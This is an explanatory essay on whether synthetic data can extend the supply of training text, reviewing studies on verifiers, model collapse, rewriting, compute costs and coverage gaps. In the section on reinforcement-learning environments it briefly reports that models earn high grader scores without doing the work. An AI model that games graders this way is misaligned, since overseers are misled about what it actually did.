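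Even a perfect verifier isn't always enough. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) assumed a verifier that accepts an answer only if it lies within a fixed distance of the truth. Retraining without this check left the model's original error in place and added new noise. With the check, the original error could shrink in proportion to the fourth power of the ratio between the permitted distance and the randomness of the answers, so halving the permitted distance would cut the error about sixteenfold.

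This works only if the answers vary enough, though too much randomness also hurts. When the answers vary less than the model's typical error, the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions the model already handles well, so the model learns little from them. If developers update only some of the model's parameters, a stricter check can increase the error, because fewer examples pass and errors in the fixed parameters then do more damage. These results imply that Lambert's best-of-N method works only if some of the attempts are better than the model's usual answer.

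A filter can also cause the narrowing it is supposed to prevent. Yi and colleagues noticed that their image verifier rejected too many hard-to-generate digits, which reduced variety. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) extends this point to verifiers with access to only part of the data. Such a verifier favours whatever resembles its own part and is likely to reject rare cases from elsewhere. Lambert's claim therefore holds for accurate filters with broad coverage, but not for those that are consistently wrong or too narrow.

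### Whether generated text can replace human text

In his 2026 lecture, Lambert called model collapse "an outdated worry". He said it is mostly a failure of "unfiltered, single-model, self-training loops" and that developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several teacher models, removing duplicates and filtering strictly. There is strong evidence for keeping human data and good evidence for filtering, provided the filter itself is good. The experiments above did not test using several teacher models or removing duplicates. Lambert is probably right that a competent laboratory can use synthetic data without ruining its models.

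But the exhaustion objection doesn't depend on synthetic data doing harm, because scaling would still slow down if generated text were harmless but taught models very little. In the regression case, the accumulated dataset is ten times the size of the original batch by the tenth model. Accumulating data avoids collapse, but that model's error is 1.55 units, compared with 1 unit for a model trained only on the original batch and about 0.1 units for one trained on ten times as much real data.

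Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* makes the same distinction, noting that synthetic data can complement human data but that nobody knows whether it can replace human data entirely. Pablo Villalobos, the lead author of Epoch AI's estimate, told Transformer that the filters developers already use against spam should catch low-quality AI text in web scrapes. Filtering addresses the problem of AI text polluting the web data, but it doesn't supply new text for models to learn from.

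The theory allows synthetic data to replace real data where a reliable verifier exists. Sheen and Zhou's model keeps improving over repeated rounds without any new real data, as long as the verifier is strict enough relative to the randomness of the answers. Mathematics and code come closest to meeting that condition. In history or news, filtering can't recover a fact that is missing from both the model and the verifier.

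## How far synthetic data stretches the supply

A language model gets what it knows from its training data, so it seems that text it generates should have nothing new to teach the next model. Information theory has a precise version of this objection, the data processing inequality. If W is some fact about the world, X is the human text and Y is whatever a model generates from X, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

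where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. Rewriting or recombining the text can lose information about W but can't add any.

### What a model can add to its own data

The inequality is a theorem, but its measure of the information in X includes everything a reader with unlimited computing power could work out from X. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong measure for a real learner, whose computing power is limited. One of their examples is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which started with only the rules of chess and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Those rules fit in a short program and in principle determine the best move in every position. In the classical sense, AlphaZero therefore learned nothing that wasn't already in the rules, but nobody could have worked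 out its strategies from them without an enormous amount of computation.

Not all computation is useful in this way. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the output of three simple, deterministic rules for updating a row of cells that are either on or off. One rule produced a repeating pattern, which the models learned almost at once. Another produced output so irregular that they learned nothing. The third produced a mix of order and disorder, and the models kept learning from it as training went on. Even so, what a model learns this way may not help it with any other task.

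Ordinary training also leaves much of the information in a text unused. A model that has read "A is B" often can't answer a question that needs "B is A". Because training treats each document separately, the model can also miss the connection between a scientific paper and the code that implements it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tried to recover such connections in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2026). They paired related documents, trained a model to write the second document in each pair from the first, and used that model, rather than a stronger one, to write new documents from old ones.

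They then trained models on a trillion tokens, of which only 50 billion were unique human text. At 3 billion parameters, adding the generated documents raised average accuracy on factual and common-sense questions by 0.84 percentage points compared with only repeating the human text. A model with almost ten times as much unique text gained 1.73 points. At 6 billion parameters, the gains were 1.32 and 2.26 points respectively. The method therefore gave about half the benefit of the extra human text, although that benefit was itself small. Factual errors also appeared in 6.5% of the larger model's documents, compared with 1.8% of real ones.

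The inequality doesn't apply when information comes from outside, such as from a good verifier. Outside information can also come from a rewriter trained on more text than the model it is helping to train. Many studies of synthetic data use such a rewriter, so their results are less relevant to a laboratory whose own model is already the best available.

### Rewriting existing text

Most synthetic pretraining data comes from rewriting, in which a model restates an existing document in another style. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, from October 2025, Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages as clear encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers. With larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster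 than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster. A rewriter with 8 billion parameters did better than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion did no better than the one with 8 billion.

This doesn't mean that rewriting makes a fixed stock of text go 5 to 10 times as far. Kang and colleagues compared the mixtures with unfiltered web text, so some of the gain probably came from cleaning up bad pages, which developers already do with filters. Their models also had plenty of web text available, so the experiment measured how quickly a model learns rather than what happens when new text runs out.

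Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, tested scarcity directly by giving each model in their main experiments only a tenth of its compute-optimal amount of human text. Their method, SynPro, uses a 1-billion-parameter model to rephrase each document and to turn it into other forms, such as questions with answers. Reinforcement learning rewards this generator for writing well, staying faithful to the source and covering what the model in training has not yet learned. Whenever training stalls, the researchers update the generator and use it to write a new batch.

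The table gives the results in effective tokens, based on average scores on nine tests.

| Model size (parameters) | Human text available | Effective tokens with repetition | Effective tokens with SynPro | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.4 billion | 2.9 billion | 9.9 billion | 3.4 |
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2 |
| 400 million | 1.2 billion | 7.9 billion | 67.6 billion | 8.6 |
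| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7 |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4 |

Yu and Xiong give 3.4 to 5.2 as their main range. The 8.6 figure is less reliable because scores had almost stopped rising at that point. Going from 48 to 61 billion tokens of unique text improved the average by only 0.12 percentage points, so a tiny difference in score produces a large difference in effective tokens.

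SynPro's results also varied by benchmark. At 2 billion parameters, its average of 58.6% beat both repetition (54.5%) and a model trained only on unique human text (57.8%). But on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, SynPro scored 53.9%, below the unique-text model's 56.5%. Its biggest lead was on CommonsenseQA, a set of short multiple-choice questions, so some of the gain may come from practice with questions and answers. The generator also started as an existing model trained on far more than the few billion tokens in the experiment, though the faithfulness reward limited how much of that extra knowledge could enter the synthetic text.

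### Counting the cost of rewriting

These ratios leave out the computation that goes into generating the text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, published in October, included it. Their formula for the total is

C = 6ND + 4N_r·RD.

The first term is the usual training compute. In the second, R is the fraction of the D training tokens that are rewrites, and N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter. For each token, the rewriter uses about 2N_r operations to read the original and another 2N_r to write the new version. If the rewriter is as large as the model and half the training text is rewrites, rewriting takes a quarter of the total compute. If a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter supplies 32% of the text for a 22-billion-parameter model, rewriting takes less than 2%.

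Roberts and colleagues accounted for this drawback in a scaling law that predicts the best share of rewrites for a given amount of compute. When human text was plentiful, the best share rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. The 22-billion-parameter model, which they trained with 10²² FLOP, predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 collections, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute.

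Their other experiments more closely resemble the data wall. They limited the human text to 5 billion tokens and used it to train a rewriter the same size as the final model. They also fine-tuned the rewriter on 1,000 documents rewritten by a much stronger model, GLM-5.2, but these came to only 7 million tokens and can't have added much outside knowledge.

At every size up to 3 billion parameters, models trained partly on the rewrites outperformed both the rewriter and the best model trained on the human text alone. For the largest model, human text alone stopped helping after about three passes. The best share of rewrites rose from 13% with a compute budget of three passes to 71% with a budget of 24. On question answering, however, human text alone stayed ahead up to a budget of six passes. These results are good evidence against the information objection, because the rewriter contained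 almost no information that wasn't in the same 5 billion tokens.

The study by Roberts and colleagues is weaker evidence about how much rewriting would help a large laboratory. Its human text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The gains were smaller with another collection, DCLM, perhaps because DCLM was already better, though Yu and Xiong found large gains on DCLM with a different method. Roberts and colleagues tried only four styles of rewriting and one rewriter in each setting. Their formula also omits the compute used to train the rewriter. At one pass over the text, this compute equals a third of their smallest budget but 4% of their largest.

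### Whether larger models gain as much

The most discouraging result comes from Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They put the value of reused text into the Chinchilla formula for a model's loss:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/(D + ηD′)ᵇ.

D is the amount of new human text, D′ is the amount of repeated or rewritten text, and η is the value of a token of D′ relative to a new one. As D′ grows, ηD′ approaches a ceiling, which is lower for larger models. With the fitted values and 20 tokens per parameter, rewriting can add the equivalent of at most about seven times the original text for a 100-million-parameter model, but only about 3% of it for a 7-billion-parameter model. The ceiling for repetition falls more slowly and is still about 1.5 times the original text at 7 billion parameters.

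If this is right, rewriting does almost nothing for frontier models. But the largest model in the fit had 600 million parameters, so the 7-billion figure is a long extrapolation. In contrast, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports larger gains for models with 1.5 billion parameters than for those with 300 million, and Yang and colleagues found larger gains at 6 billion than at 3 billion. SynPro's ratio, however, fell from 5.2 to 3.4 between its smallest and largest models.

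Roberts and colleagues offer their 22-billion-parameter model as a counterexample to Qin and colleagues, since rewrites cut its average error from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte. It is not a clean counterexample, because human text was plentiful in that experiment and the model saw only about 75 billion tokens by the compute formula, or 3.4 per parameter. Qin and colleagues, too, expect rewriting to work better when text is scarce relative to model size. About a third of the improvement came from a single collection of computer code, which the rewriter had trained on much more than the model had. On C4, a standard collection of web pages, rewrites made no difference. None of these experiments restricted the human text available to a model above 6 billion parameters, so it is still unknown how well rewriting works for larger models when human text is limited, which is the case that matters most.

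### How many years this buys

If the compute used to train the largest models grows fourfold a year, the compute-optimal amount of text doubles every year, so multiplying the stock of text by m makes it last log₂ m years longer. SynPro's ratios of 3.4 and 5.2 would add 1.8 and 2.4 years, moving Epoch's median date for using up the stock from 2028 to about 2030. Epoch's estimate can be multiplied by these ratios because both the estimate and the ratios already include the benefit of repetition.

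This calculation does not appear in any of the studies. It is a rough extrapolation from models of at most 2 billion parameters to models hundreds of times larger, and the result is sensitive to the assumptions. If datasets keep growing at their historical 2.4-fold a year, the delay is 1.4 to 1.9 years. If the 3% ceiling from Qin and colleagues applies, the delay is about two weeks. Even stretching the supply tenfold would delay the wall by only 3.3 years. Rewriting could postpone the wall indefinitely only if the multiplier kept growing along with computation.

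### Tasks with checkable answers

Post-training needs much less text than pretraining. A developer can have a model write mathematics problems or programming tasks and use best-of-N sampling to get correct solutions to train on. Even the 10 billion tokens of OpenThoughts 3 are 0.003% of Epoch's estimate of the stock of human text. At this stage, developers are short of good tasks rather than text.

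Developers get many of these tasks from reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can act and a grader scores the result. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter, Gradient Updates. An environment might be a software project with a failing test, where the grader checks that the test now passes. It might also be a copy of a spreadsheet program, where the grader compares the model's table with a reference solution. Developers also reuse successful attempts as ordinary training examples, so the same environment can produce synthetic text.

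The interviewees mostly said a task costs $200 to $2,000. Quality matters more than price, because a laboratory may spend around $2,400 on computation for each task, which a bad task wastes. The model learns nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, so some buyers want at least 2% or 3% of attempts to succeed. Models also get high scores without doing the work, and builders need many rounds of testing to prevent this. Several interviewees said the hardest part was producing more tasks without lowering their quality. Computers can generate almost unlimited attempts, but people still do much of the work of deciding what counts as success.

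Developers of released models use synthetic data at both stages. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, a lecture by the Nvidia researcher Tramel (2026), collects some of their disclosures. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2, found that one pass over ten different rewrites of a text worked at least as well as ten passes over a single rewrite. Nvidia's report on Nemotron 3 Nano describes 9 million generated science and technology questions with worked answers. The questions were inspired by passages, but the model answered them without access to the passages, so that it had to reason instead of copying. Making these questions 4% to 8% of the training mixture improved results in mathematics, code and general knowledge.

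Tramel also cites an experiment by Akter and colleagues in which reasoning examples, mostly mathematics, made up a fifth of an 8-billion-parameter model's pretraining data. Its coding score after pretraining rose from 41% to 50%. After reinforcement learning the gap was wider, with 32% against 13% on a harder coding test. Early exposure to reasoning seems to make later training more effective. Moonshot thought rewriting was worth doing for Kimi K2, which is far larger than the 7 billion parameters at which Qin and colleagues expect rewriting to stop working. However, this doesn't show how much human text the rewrites replaced.

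### Skills that nobody has recorded

Total token counts are a poor measure of whether the data covers what a model needs to learn. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) separates three kinds of shortage, a distinction it credits to Herbie Bradley. Developers may have too little of a familiar kind of data (quantity), data that shows a skill done badly (quality), or no data on the skill at all (coverage). Rewriting mostly helps with quantity, and verifiers can raise quality. Gaps in coverage are a more serious objection than a shortage of web pages, because neither method does much to fill them. A model can't rewrite a document that doesn't exist, and many skills have no automatic check.

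Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from July 2026, makes the case that such gaps will slow AI progress. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, argues that AI research depends on skills people learn through experience, such as operating a huge computing cluster or judging which experiments are worth running. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed would expect months of recording before anyone could start, then a failed first attempt and enough further delays to add several years.

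Synthetic data may not help here, because a model can't generate realistic examples of a messy workplace it doesn't understand. The supply of experts to hire is also limited. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for frontier laboratories, told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world", referring to people skilled at attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses.

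Forethought replied in September that missing data would slow progress without stopping it. It expects AI systems to automate AI research first, where a company can study every failure and run its own experiments. Those systems would then look for a learning algorithm that needs as few examples as a person does. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master both, so an algorithm developed on digital tasks might also work for real jobs. A modest amount of new data would then be enough. A thousand people recording their work for four months would provide more than 300 years of experience in a job. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled how long this process takes.

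Human learning shows that such an algorithm is possible, but not that AI systems would find it quickly. The argument also applies only once AI can match human researchers, and Reed claims that missing data will delay that point. Forethought considers data shortages a plausible cause of significant delay in automating AI research, and thinks limits on data quantity and quality are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs.
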